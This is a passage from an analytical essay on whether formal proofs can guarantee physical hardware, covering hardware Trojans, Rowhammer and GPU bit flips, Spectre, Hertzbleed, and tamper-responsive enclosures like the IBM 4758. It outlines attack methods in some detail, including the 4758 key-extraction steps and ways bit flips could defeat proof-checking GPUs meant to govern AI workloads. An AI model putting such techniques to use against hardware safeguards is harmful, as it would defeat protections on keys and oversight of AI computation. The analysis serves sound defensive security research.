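Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly made proofs about RTL more realistic, without extending them to later design stages. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge proved a core created by Microsoft equivalent to its official instruction-set specification, for runs of any length. Unlike Silver, this core is meant for commercial products. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* includes a proof that one component of a Kôika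 design, the arithmetic unit, meets the instruction set's requirements. *VeriLadder* reaches the netlist, but relies on Yosys and an equivalence checker to do so. None of these projects includes a machine-checked proof about a layout.

### From gates to a layout

The programs that place the cells and route the wires also add circuitry to the design. Long wires need amplifiers, and the clock signal needs its own branching network so that it reaches all registers at nearly the same time. The engineers run the equivalence checker again on the result.

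Chips made in a factory also get scan chains, which join the registers into long rows so that a testing machine can load any values and read out the results. Without them, manufacturers would struggle to find broken gates. But anyone who can switch on the test mode can use a scan chain to set the register that drives the valve, or to read a secret key. Scan chains are usually added after the RTL is finished, so the theorem about the RTL doesn't cover them. The equivalence check then compares the designs with the test mode off, and somebody has to make sure it stays off once the chip is in the synthesizer.

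The RTL proof assumes that every result is ready when the clock ticks, so timing has to be checked separately. If the clock ticks once per nanosecond and the signal from the signature check takes 1.2 nanoseconds to arrive, the register stores the old value. A static timing analysis program adds up the delays along each path, using figures the factory measured for its cells. Its result is reliable only if those figures are accurate and the chip stays within the range of voltages and temperatures they cover.

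Engineers run two further checks on the layout. Design-rule checking confirms that wires are wide enough and far enough apart for the factory to make them. Layout-versus-schematic checking identifies the transistors and their connections from the shapes in the layout and compares them with the netlist. In principle, one could verify the program that does this, as Lööw verified his compiler, because the layout is still a file. In practice, chip companies trust the vendors' software.

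### Masks, wafers and packages

A factory makes a chip by projecting light through masks, plates that each carry the shapes for one layer. The factory deliberately makes the masks different from the layout. Light blurs shapes smaller than its wavelength, so the factory distorts the mask until the blurred result comes out right. It also adds pieces of unconnected metal to keep each layer flat. The customer therefore usually can't check the masks by comparing them directly with the layout, and would need the factory's own model of how light and chemicals behave.

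Some customers never see the complete layout because factories treat the insides of their cells as trade secrets. The designer gets only each cell's outline and connection points, and the factory fills in the transistors at the end. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how suitable such cell libraries are for Trojans, which are malicious changes to hardware.

After manufacture, machines test every chip, mostly through the scan chains, for gates that give wrong answers because of dust or faulty wires. These tests are good at finding defects in the designer's gates, but they provide little evidence about whether somebody added a gate that does nothing until it receives a signal.

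Another company often saws the wafer into chips and packages them. Someone there could swap a chip for another with the same label, or put a second chip in the package. X-ray images can help detect an added chip.

### What a factory could change

In 2016, Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed that a factory could insert a back door, which they called A2, by adding as little as one gate. They placed a capacitor, a component that stores charge, in an empty spot of a finished layout. The capacitor collects a little charge each time a chosen nearby wire switches, and the charge leaks away if the wire stops switching. A program that makes the wire switch often enough fills the capacitor, which then flips a register that controls the program's privileges.

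Yang and colleagues had a processor manufactured with this change. The attack worked, and none of the ordinary programs they ran set it off. A proof about the RTL gives no protection, because the proof still holds for the design and the digital model does not represent a partly charged capacitor. Tiago Perez and Samuel Pagliarini of Tallinn University of Technology later took only a little over an hour each time to add Trojans to finished layouts, and demonstrated the Trojans on a manufactured chip.

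An even smaller change alters only the dopants, traces of other elements that determine how a transistor's silicon conducts. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues proposed changing the dopants in a few existing transistors so that some gates always output the same value, while the wires and the shapes of the transistors stay the same. On paper, they applied this to a random number generator based on one of Intel's. The altered generator would still pass its built-in self-test and standard statistical tests, but an attacker who knew about the change could guess a 128-bit number by trying only about 2³² (four billion) values, which takes a modern computer seconds or minutes.

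Nobody has published proof that a commercial factory has done either. The experiments show that doing so is feasible, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect their adversary to try whatever is feasible.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

In the most thorough public test of imaging, published in 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues split into two teams. The red team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre manufacturing generations. The blue team took electron-microscope images of the manufactured chips and used software to compare them with the original layouts. It found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where the researchers thought a better microscope would have helped.

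The software raised about 500 false alarms among roughly 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. A person can look at 500 images in a day, but at the same rate a chip with three billion cells would produce a million false alarms. The 28-nanometre process is also several generations behind those used for the chips that run large AI models.

The 37/40 detection rate is for changes that the red team made to represent Trojans in general. It can't be taken as the probability of catching an attacker, who can read the paper and choose the sort of change that the blue team missed. Images of shapes may also not show dopants. In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal dopant changes because differently doped areas appear brighter or darker, but someone has to strip the chip down to the right layer first.

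Preparing a chip for an electron microscope destroys it, so a buyer can examine only samples. Suppose somebody has altered one chip in a hundred. If the buyer picks k chips at random, the chance that she gets at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

which reaches 95% at k = 299. Fortunately for her, a change to the masks affects every chip made with them, and a second set of masks can cost millions of dollars. One chip is then enough, provided the microscope can see the change. Sampling works much worse against someone who swaps a single chip on its way to a biohazard laboratory.

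The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a method for checking individual chips. Silicon lets some infrared light through, so if a chip is mounted face down on its circuit board with its back exposed, a slightly modified ordinary camera can photograph its circuits from behind without damaging it. The wavelength of infrared light is too long to show single gates on a modern chip, but the pictures show the size and arrangement of larger blocks. Huang combines the pictures with self-tests. A hidden circuit could supply the right answers to a self-test, but it would have to be large enough to see in the pictures.

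Dividing the work between the two checks is sensible, but neither would catch A2, because it is too small for the camera to detect and stays idle during the self-test.

### Protected factories and transparent designs

Tegmark and Omohundro cite a *WIRED* report on the A2 attack and, like its headline, call the attack "demonically clever". They write that "provably protected manufacturing" and a reliable record of the chip's history afterwards can prevent it. They also call for research on "Design for Transparency", so that people can inspect hardware and detect dangerous flaws with provably high confidence. Such a design would guarantee that the available sensors detect attacks above a certain level.

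Proving that a chip factory is protected is a larger problem than the one the proof is meant to solve. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on machines from many companies, and the proof would need a model of all these steps and machines and of the staff. The machines also contain chips, which came from earlier factories without such proofs. One could start with small, old-fashioned chips that people have inspected thoroughly and use them to guard the next factory. This might gradually reduce the number of people one has to trust, but it relies on the initial inspection.

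Records are more practical. If each company signs for the chips it receives and passes on, a buyer can notice a missing or duplicated chip. A photograph taken at the factory could help the buyer recognize the same chip later. But neither signed records nor factory-installed keys protect against a dishonest factory.

Splitting the work reduces the need to trust any one company. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and another adds most of the wires, so the first doesn't know what each transistor is for. An attack then usually requires both factories to be dishonest. In October 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a method for estimating how much worse a threat becomes when attackers at different stages cooperate. FPGAs give similar protection, because the factory doesn't know which cells will later hold the signature check. The factory could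 still tamper with the circuitry that loads the configuration, which is in the same place on every copy of the chip.

Design for transparency looks like the most promising of the proposals, because one can state what it would have to achieve. Write H for all the readings that an honest copy of the design could give, allowing for ordinary variation between chips, and C for a stated class of malicious changes. The guarantee is

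∀x ∈ C: Reading(x) ∉ H

The guarantee would be that every chip with a change from the class C gives a reading outside H, the set of readings that unaltered chips give. Drawing H too narrowly causes false alarms, like the 500 in the Bochum study, and drawing it too widely lets changes go undetected. Engineers also have to measure enough chips to find the limits of H, so the guarantee would rest partly on statistics. It would cover only the changes in C.

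The designer can make C larger by giving the attacker less room. She can fill the empty spots of the layout with working gates that a self-test covers, leaving no space for an extra capacitor. *T-TER* (2019) proposes running guard wires beside the most sensitive wires, so that a factory can't connect anything to them without moving or cutting a guard wire, which the customer can detect by measurement. She can also choose an older manufacturing generation, whose features are easier to see. A signature check for a DNA synthesizer doesn't need a fast chip, and the blue team found every change at 90 nanometres. An older generation won't work for large AI accelerators, which are useful because they pack in so many tiny transistors.

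### Proof, statistics and trust

The links between the specification and the synthesizer's valve wire have very different support.

| Link | Best support so far | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to RTL | Machine-checked theorems, as for Silver | Proof |
| RTL to netlist | *Lutsig* for small designs, equivalence checkers for the rest | Proof for small designs, otherwise trust in a checker |
| Netlist to layout | Equivalence, timing and layout checks by vendors' software | Trust in software, and measured cell delays |
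| Layout to masks | The factory's own models and inspection | Trust |
| Masks to chip | Electrical tests, and imaging of samples | Statistics for defects and visible changes, trust for the rest |
| Chip to finished machine | Records, X-rays and infrared images | Mostly trust |

Proofs could plausibly cover the second and third rows within a few years, because those rows concern files, AI has become very good at proofs about files, and *Lutsig* has shown one way to do it. More proofs won't help much with the last three rows, where progress depends on microscopes, older and simpler chips, and using companies that don't all answer to the same government.

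A careful synthesizer manufacturer could already get considerable assurance that a chip matches its design. She could put the signature check on its own small chip made with an older manufacturing process, compile it with two unrelated tools, publish the layout, and pay an outside laboratory to image a few chips from each batch. A regulator who wanted the same assurance about a data centre full of AI accelerators would have to trust the factory for most of it.

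## Physical effects that the digital model leaves out

Even if the factory is honest and every transistor in the synthesizer's controller matches the layout, a theorem about the controller can be false of the real device. The theorem treats the chip as a digital machine, but the physical chip is an electrical circuit.

### Zeros, ones and ticks

A wire in a chip can carry any voltage within its range. Designers treat the voltage as 0 below one level and as 1 above another, such as 0.3 and 0.7 volts on a chip with a 1-volt supply. Each gate turns a slightly wrong input voltage into a nearly correct output, so small disturbances die out. Registers copy their inputs only when the clock ticks, so voltages can vary between ticks as long as they settle in time. An engineer can then ignore voltages and describe the chip as a function from the bits at one tick to the bits at the next, which is called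 the digital abstraction. CyBOK's *Hardware Security* (2021), part of a reference work on cybersecurity, calls such models of how components behave essential for dividing chip design into layers.

The digital model omits most of what happens in the silicon, and it counts each clock tick as one step however long the tick lasts. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges, which leak away, faster when the chip is hot. A dip in the supply voltage slows the gates, and a cosmic ray can flip a stored bit. The chip also gives off heat and radio waves that someone nearby can measure. Designers leave safety margins, but they choose them for ordinary use. An attacker can create unusual conditions, sometimes using only software.

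### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory is usually DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows, each with a control wire. To read anything in a row, the chip raises the voltage on that wire, copies out the whole row, and later lowers the voltage. Because the charges leak, the chip refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds.

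In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that opening and closing a row of memory cells very often makes cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips, an effect now known as Rowhammer. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. In the most sensitive module, 139,000 accesses were enough to flip a bit. These take about 7 milliseconds, a ninth of the time between refreshes. A short program that only read memory and needed no special privileges flipped about 11,000 bits per pass on one Intel machine and at most a few dozen on an AMD machine.

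Proofs about software rely on an axiom about memory. If M is the memory before a step of the program and M′ is the memory after it, then

M′(b) = M(b) for every address b that the step does not write to.

The seL4 proof that one program can't change another program's data needs this axiom at every step. The axiom was false on the machines that Kim and colleagues tested, so the theorem, though still correct, doesn't apply to them.

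In the synthesizer, an attacker who has taken over the internet-facing program could make it read its own memory very fast, which might flip the bit that means "valves may open" in the other program's memory. Proof-carrying code wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the internet-facing program reads only memory it is allowed to read, so a proof that it respects its memory limits would be valid.

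### Fixes that wore out

Kim and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Each time a row opens, the memory also refreshes its neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that a neighbour goes through N openings without a refresh is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If each opening of a memory row triggers an extra refresh with probability p = 0.001, and an attacker needs N = 139,000 openings to disturb a cell, the defence fails with probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. But manufacturers have since shrunk the cells, which made them easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which N fell to 10,000 in the next generation of computer memory and to 4,800 in phone memory. With N = 4,800, the same defence fails about once in 120 attempts, and an attacker can make many attempts per second. Raising p to 0.03 restores the margin but requires thirty times as many extra refreshes. A proof that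 this defence works therefore depends on a measured value of N, which changes with every generation of chips.

Manufacturers mostly chose a different fix, in which the memory keeps track of the rows that open most often and refreshes their neighbours. Researchers found that the tracker could follow only a limited number of rows and monitored activity only at certain moments. They exploited each limit to get past it, and one group flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte. By 2026, others had also flipped bits in the newest generation, DDR5, which corrects some errors inside the chip.

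To guard against a flaw that changes stored data, a newer standard has the memory count how often each row opens and pause for extra refreshes when a count gets too high. In 2025, Jeonghyun Woo and colleagues showed that other programs can notice these pauses and infer from them what a victim's program is doing, so the fix created an information leak.

### Bit flips in GPUs

Tegmark and Omohundro want GPUs to refuse programs without proofs, so it matters whether the contents of a GPU's memory can change after the checker has approved them. Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes. They produced only eight flips in the four memory banks they attacked, but a single well-placed flip lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. SecurityWeek reports a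 fall in accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits setting its scale, and flipping the highest of those five turns 0.5 into 32,768.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores check bits next to the data. On these cards it appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes, repairing one wrong bit per block and detecting two. The Toronto researchers had run their attack with error correction turned off.

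Several groups published stronger attacks over the following year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with error correction off. With error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000. Each such error stops the GPU until somebody resets it. They also showed that an ordinary user's program could gain full control of the machine despite error correction.

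Error correction was an excellent defence while flips were rare, but it can fail when two flips land in the same block, and the number of such failures grows with the square of the number of flips. If n flips land at random among B blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about n²/2B. Half a gigabyte has about 34 million blocks, so for the eight flips of 2025 the figure is about one in a million. On the most vulnerable card in 2026, the researchers found about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte. The formula predicts about 265 pairs, and they found 306 double flips.

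These cards are workstation models, whereas the largest AI accelerators use a different type of memory, HBM. In laboratory tests of an older version of HBM, bits flipped after a memory row was opened about 20,000 times. Those tests don't show that an attack on a working accelerator would succeed.

### Leaks that careful code did not prevent

Programmers who write cryptographic code have long tried to keep secrets from affecting its running time. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the rules they followed until 2018. A program should not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or give a secret to an instruction whose speed depends on its input. People proved that programs followed these rules.

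Spectre, an attack that researchers announced in January 2018, showed that a processor can follow its instruction set and still leak secrets. A fast processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing instructions on that path before the branch is resolved. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work has already moved data into the cache, which makes later reads of that data faster. An attacker can measure the difference and infer secrets that the program would never read if executed as written. A proof that a processor correctly implements its instruction set doesn't rule this out, because the instruction set doesn't describe the cache or the time that instructions take.

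Hertzbleed, which another group announced in June 2022, affected code that takes the same number of clock cycles whatever the secret is, and so had seemed to take the same time. Many processors slow their clock when they use too much power, and power use depends slightly on the data, so the running time can depend on the secret. Three billion cycles take one second at 3 gigahertz, but about 1.03 seconds at 2.9 gigahertz. The researchers recovered complete secret keys from two implementations of a cryptographic scheme just by sending requests to the servers running them.

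### Enlarging the model

When someone discovers an effect that the model leaves out, the usual response is to add it to the model and prove the theorem again. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) did this for Spectre. A leakage contract lists what each instruction may reveal, and the hardware designer promises that the hardware will reveal nothing more. One of Reineke's examples is a processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract would allow every division to reveal whether its divisor is 0 or 1.

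Write L(s) for everything that the contract allows to leak when the machine starts in state s, and T(s) for everything the attacker observes. For any two starting states whose caches and other hidden parts agree, the hardware designer proves

if L(s) = L(s′), then T(s) = T(s′).

The programmer proves that L(s) = L(s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in their secrets. Together, the two proofs imply that the attacker's observations don't depend on the secrets. The programmer doesn't need to know how the processor works inside, and the designer of the next processor knows which guarantee the new design must meet.

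Researchers have proved such contracts for small open-source processors. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) also proves one for a simple processor that executes instructions out of order. Reineke writes that the methods don't yet scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are also secret. Researchers test those processors from the outside and have found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD chips. Arm and Intel now offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever the data, but this doesn't rule out leaks from the processor's wrong guesses.

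### Knox and Parfait

Anish Athalye and his colleagues at MIT proved properties of complete devices, each with one particular program running on one particular processor, rather than dividing the work between hardware and software as contracts do. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) uses their first system, Knox, to verify three small devices: one that stores a backup key behind a PIN, one that hashes passwords, and one that generates one-time login codes. The proofs use the same strict relation as those for Athalye's signing device, so the devices may reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows, even through timing.

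Checking this condition with Knox revealed a bug in the backup device, which allows ten wrong PINs. An early version took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the counter after a correct one, so someone who cut the power at the right moment could make wrong guesses that never counted. The code gave correct answers and recovered properly from crashes, so a proof of ordinary correctness could have missed the bug.

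Parfait, the successor to Knox, splits the proof into layers and can handle the arithmetic in public-key signatures, which Knox couldn't. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues used Parfait to verify two applications on each of two processors. Checking the signing device took 80 hours of computer time for one processor and 100 for the other, but adapting the proofs to the second processor took the researchers only two hours. The device makes about one signature per second, roughly a twelfth the speed of commercial products, mostly because the verified compiler produces slow code.

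Parfait checks the actual circuit, so it doesn't need to assume how long instructions take. The verified cryptography library HACL*, by contrast, assumes that multiplication takes the same time for all numbers, which is false on Arm's Cortex-M3 processor.

Each method still leaves something out:

| Method | What the attacker can observe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules before Spectre | Branches, memory addresses, slow and fast instructions | Wrong guesses, clock speed, power use, faults |
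| Timing contracts | When each instruction finishes | Power use, heat, faults |
| Knox | Every output wire at every cycle | Power use, heat, radio waves, faults, voltages out of range, public-key signatures |
| Parfait | Every output wire at every cycle | As for Knox, except that it handles signatures; also fast processors |

Researchers have begun to close some of these gaps. In 2022, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proved that Ibex, one of the processors that Parfait uses, satisfies a contract about its power use, although the proof relies on a model of how the circuit's activity determines its power use. Zhao (2024) extended the definition behind Knox to devices that contain true random number generators.

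The Knox team left out power use and unusual voltages because a remote attacker is unlikely to measure a device's power use or alter its voltage. Hertzbleed, an attack announced a month before the Knox paper appeared, weakens the argument about power because it lets a remote attacker infer power use from timing. A device with a fixed clock speed avoids this, but the proof doesn't require one, so the designer has to know to choose it.

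### Modelling the memory chip

Omohundro thinks the fixes for Rowhammer have been makeshift. In 2024, he suggested that a full solution would need a formal model of the memory chip that includes its electromagnetism and the physics of its materials. Engineers could use the model to work out every dangerous pattern of memory use and then translate programs into equivalent ones that provably avoid those patterns.

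The simplest theorem of this kind would be

if Opens(r, w) < N for every row r and every refresh period w, then no bit flips.

The translator would make sure that programs meet the condition. This would fit well with compliant GPUs, which already require a proof for every program, because the proof could include the limit on openings. It would also stop a malicious customer on a shared GPU, provided that nobody could run an untranslated program.

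N is hard to find. Kim and colleagues suggested three ways in which one row could disturb another: electromagnetic coupling between the control wires, unwanted conducting bridges, and damage from energetic electrons that builds up over hundreds of hours. They said they couldn't settle the matter without analysing the chips at the level of individual devices. Bridges are manufacturing faults that differ from chip to chip, and electron damage grows with use, so N might depend on the chip and its age. Twelve years later, *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) is still trying to reconcile experiments with device-level models.

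An engineer could choose a cautious value of N = 1,000 for a chip whose weakest cell flips after 4,800 openings, which would be a reasonable margin if only the number of openings mattered. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that keeping a row open for longer also disturbs its neighbours, and can reduce the number of openings needed to flip a bit by a factor of ten or more. The weakest cell might then flip after 480 openings, and the theorem with N = 1,000 would be false. A physical model could have predicted this effect if it had included the right mechanism. Without that mechanism, the proof would have given the engineer unjustified confidence in the margin.

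### Whether the enlargements come to an end

If Carroll is right about the Core Theory, the sequence of larger models ends. But every model that engineers can use comes well before that end and leaves out effects that somebody has judged too small to matter.

A proof inside such a model can't show that this judgement is right. That would require experiments or a more detailed model, and the more detailed model would raise the same question. Even if the experiments have been done, the people who write the proofs may not know about them. Memory manufacturers had known that cells can disturb one another since Intel's first commercial DRAM chip, and Intel filed patents on "row hammer" in 2012, two years before the public study.

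Designers could also remove mechanisms from the device, so that the model has less to leave out. The synthesizer's controller could use static memory, which holds each bit in a small loop of transistors and needs no refresh. It could run at a fixed clock speed, without branch prediction, and it wouldn't need to be fast, since one signature check per second would be plenty. If it ran only one program, an attacker could only send it jobs, which gives much less control over its physics than running programs on it. This protection would be incomplete, since the Hertzbleed researchers only sent requests, and others have flipped bits in memory using network traffic alone. But a small team could examine such a controller for every known effect, and if years passed without a new one being found, that would be real but inconclusive evidence that the list is complete.

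The operator of an AI data centre can't simplify in this way, because the accelerators need dense memory and have to run customers' programs. It has to rely on the list of physical effects that researchers have found so far, and that list has been changing quickly. NVIDIA recommended error correction against Rowhammer in July 2025, and in April 2026 the Toronto researchers told the company they had bypassed it.

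## Devices that erase their secrets when attacked

Some of the proposed devices have to hold a secret key. A chip could use one to sign a statement of which design it implements, or to answer a server that works out the chip's location from how long its replies take. Suppose the DNA synthesizer also used a key to sign a monthly log of every sequence it had made. Anyone who opened the case and copied the key could make whatever they liked and sign an innocent-looking log on a laptop. The theorems about the synthesizer's controller would still hold, but they don't cover signatures made elsewhere with the copied key.

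The usual defence is tamper response, in which a device detects an intrusion with sensors and erases its keys before the intruder reaches them. Engineers call this erasure zeroization. Tegmark and Omohundro consider tamper detection critical for the hardware that checks proofs. They also want a physical equivalent in some places, so that, for example, a laboratory destroys its dangerous biological materials when somebody breaks in.

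Erasing a key protects only information. An intruder who doesn't care about the log can still operate the valves by connecting a laptop to them. The manufacturer could give each valve a small chip that accepts only commands authenticated with the secret key, but the intruder could then replace the valves. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest adding fuses or other destructive parts that disable the hardware itself.

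### Inside the enclosure

Banks needed such devices long before AI researchers did, to protect the keys behind cash machine PINs. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* gives a short history. Early security modules were processors in metal boxes, with a switch that cut the memory's power when somebody opened the lid. Attackers could drill through the lid, so manufacturers added tilt sensors and photocells, which react to light entering the box. They also embedded the electronics in epoxy resin, but in a few minutes alone with a module, someone could scrape the resin away with a knife and attach a probe. Engineers then wound thin wire around the electronics before adding the resin, so that scraping would break the wire.

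The IBM 4758, a card that plugs into an ordinary computer, went on sale in 1997 and is the best documented of these devices. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe its protection:

1. Flexible sheets carry several layers of fine conducting lines. A circuit monitors the lines for breaks, for contact between them and for changes in conductivity.
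2. The sheets go around the electronics like gift wrap. The only connection to the outside is a thin flexible cable that leaves between the folds, because an ordinary connector would need a hole.
3. Resin surrounds the package. The lines are not metal and closely resemble the resin, so an attacker can hardly find them or remove the resin without damaging them.
4. The keys are in static memory, which forgets its contents without power. A small battery supplies this memory and the sensors when the computer is off.
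5. If a sensor reacts, a circuit connects the memory's power supply to ground. It also isolates the memory's other wires, so that no current can enter through them. The processor plays no part in this, since an attacker might already have stopped it.

An attacker can also interfere with the device without drilling, and the designers planned for several ways of doing so.

| Attack | Effect | Defence in the 4758 |
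|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Memory keeps its contents without power | Erases the keys below a set temperature |
| Ionizing radiation | Memory keeps its contents, and circuits may fail | Erases the keys when a sensor detects it |
| Waiting for years | A bit that never changes leaves an imprint in its memory cell | Software regularly inverts the stored bits |
| Wrong supply voltage | The processor makes mistakes | Stops the processor if the voltage is low, erases the keys if it is too high |
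| Heating | The processor makes mistakes or breaks | Stops the processor, and erases the keys above the storage limit |
| Irregular clock signal | The processor makes mistakes | Generates its own clock |

### Time to detect, time to erase

Start a stopwatch when the attacker's tool touches the outermost conducting line. The key is safe if

T_detect + T_erase < T_reach

where T_detect is the time until the sensors react, T_erase is the time until the memory has really lost the key, and T_reach is the time until the attacker can read it.

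Suppose, using invented numbers, that the memory lies 3 mm behind the mesh and the drill advances half a millimetre per second, so T_reach is 6 seconds. If the circuit checks the mesh every millisecond and the memory loses its data within 100 milliseconds of a power cut, the left side is about 0.1 seconds, and T_reach is nearly 60 times as long.

Cooling the memory can reverse this result. According to the Cambridge history, memory below −20 °C keeps its contents for many minutes. If T_erase rises to five minutes, the attacker in the example wins by a factor of 50. The temperature sensor therefore has to trigger the erasure while the memory is still warm enough to lose its contents quickly. If it triggers at −10 °C and the attacker can cool the memory by one degree per second, the device has ten seconds before the memory reaches −20 °C.

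The −20 °C limit is a measurement that can go out of date. In 2002 Sergei Skorobogatov, a Cambridge researcher, tested a range of static memory chips and reported that some kept data above that temperature. A proof of the inequality that used the old figure would have been valid but would not have applied to those chips. The main memory of ordinary computers also keeps data for a while without power. In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, cooled memory modules to about −50 °C with an upside-down can of compressed air. After ten minutes without power, the modules had lost less than 1% of their bits, which left enough time to move them to another machine and read the owner's disk encryption keys.

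The inequality also assumes that the erasing circuit survives the attack. The jet from a shaped explosive charge travels at roughly 8 kilometres per second and would cross those 3 mm in less than a millionth of a second, so it could destroy the circuit before the circuit reacted. Static memory helps because it loses its contents when its power fails for any reason. To recover the secrets, the attacker would have to destroy the circuit while keeping the memory powered or cold.

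Smith and Weingart wrote that "no provably tamper-proof system exists" and described physical security as a race that would continue as attackers improved their skills and tools.

### A certificate and a hole

The US government's FIPS 140-1 standard rated the security of cryptographic devices from Level 1 to Level 4. At Level 4, an independent laboratory tried whatever physical attacks it could think of, and the manufacturer had to supply a formal proof about the software. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the IBM 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate. The paperwork came to nearly 1,000 pages.

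The standard required the device to detect any physical penetration. Taken literally, this meant detecting holes of every size, which the team found nobody could ensure or test. After long negotiations, IBM, the laboratory and the US standards institute agreed on a specification based on the best drilling technology available.

Any mesh will miss holes below some size. If its lines are 0.1 mm wide with 0.1 mm gaps between them, a hole narrower than 0.1 mm can pass through a gap without touching a line, while a hole 0.3 mm wide always cuts completely through at least one. Between those sizes, whether a hole is detected depends on how small a change in conductivity the circuit can measure. Adding layers whose lines cover each other's gaps lowers the minimum detectable size but can't eliminate it. Smith and colleagues recommended that the next version of the standard include the size of the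 largest hole allowed to go undetected, along with conditions such as whether the drill conducts electricity.

Smith and Austel began a mathematical model of the device's software in *Trusting Trusted Hardware* (1998), and the team used the theorem prover ACL2 to show that the security rules held in the finished model. The model treats tamper response as an event that can happen at any moment, so the proof covers what the software does after the sensors react, but not whether they react. The evidence that they would react came from the laboratory's attacks.

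### Keys that leave through the front door

The mesh worked, and the Cambridge researchers wrote in 2001 that they knew of no physical attack on the 4758. But the device had to accept commands for its keys to be useful, and IBM's banking software for it offered about 150.

Bond and Anderson (2001) showed in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* that issuing permitted commands in an unexpected order could defeat such devices. Their simplest example is an older bank module that built a key by combining two secret halves with XOR, so a programmer who submitted the same encrypted half twice would get a key of all zeros. He could then ask the module to encrypt the bank's PIN key with this known key, decrypt it on his own computer, and calculate any customer's PIN.

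The attack on the 4758 used triple DES, a cipher whose keys in this case had two halves of 56 bits each. To break both halves at once, an attacker would have to search 2¹¹² combinations. The software also permitted keys with two identical halves, for compatibility with older equipment, and these are only as strong as one half. The attack had four steps:

1. Make the device generate 2¹⁶ (65,536) of these weak keys and encrypt the same test message with each.
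2. Search for a key that produces any of the results. Because there are 65,536 targets, the search needs about 2⁵⁶/2¹⁶ = 2⁴⁰ guesses, or roughly a trillion.
3. After finding two weak keys, exchange their halves. The device accepts the result as a full-strength key, and the attacker knows its value.
4. Tell the device to export its other keys, encrypted with that one.

Bond and his colleague Richard Clayton carried this out. According to their University of Cambridge page, it took 20 minutes with the device, one employee's permission to combine key parts, a standard $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. IBM released a corrected version of the software in February 2002. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) showed that two newly added commands again exposed secret keys and PINs.

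These flaws support the case for formal proof because they were in the design of the commands, which is entirely digital. Researchers found another flaw in the older module with a program that worked out every possible combination of its commands. Athalye's signing device, whose specification has no operation for returning the key, shows how to rule out such flaws in a device with two commands. Doing so for a device with 150 would be much harder. The synthesizer should therefore have few commands, and its designers should not add more for convenience.

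### Covers that contain the key, and meshes that spin

The battery in a battery-powered mesh eventually runs out, and the device has to stay within its temperature range even during delivery. In 2018, Vincent Immler, Johannes Obermaier and colleagues in Germany presented an enclosure that doesn't need a battery. Its cover contains a fine mesh whose electrical capacitances differ slightly between covers because of manufacturing variations. When the device starts, it checks the mesh for breaks and then calculates its key from the measured capacitances. Drilling changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer calculate the right key.

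While the device is off, it stores no key, so there is nothing to steal or erase. T_erase matters only while the device is running, when the key is in ordinary memory. The measurements vary slightly each time, for instance with temperature, so the calculation has to tolerate small differences, but it must still fail after damage from the smallest hole that matters. The designer again has to set a limit, this time by choosing how much variation the calculation tolerates.

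In 2022 Jan Sebastian Götte and Björn Scheuermann published a design in which the mesh spins around the electronics. A coarse mesh made from ordinary circuit boards is enough, because every part of the boundary sweeps past the attacker's tool many times per second. Sensors inside the rotating part detect attempts to stop it. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a point 10 cm from the axis moves at about 10 metres per second and experiences about 110 times the acceleration of gravity. If the attacker slows the mesh to half speed, the acceleration falls to about 28 times gravity. A tool that rotates with the mesh might still work, but it is much harder to use than a drill.

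The spinning design could matter for AI chips because its mesh can have gaps that let cooling air through. The 4758's wrapping and resin trap heat, which was manageable for a plug-in card with a slow processor, but a large AI accelerator such as NVIDIA's H100 gives off up to 700 watts. Nobody has shown that the design would work for racks of accelerators, which also need thick power cables and fast data connections through the boundary. The guarantee processor proposed for such chips could have its own smaller enclosure, though its connection to the accelerator would need protection too.

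### Processor enclaves

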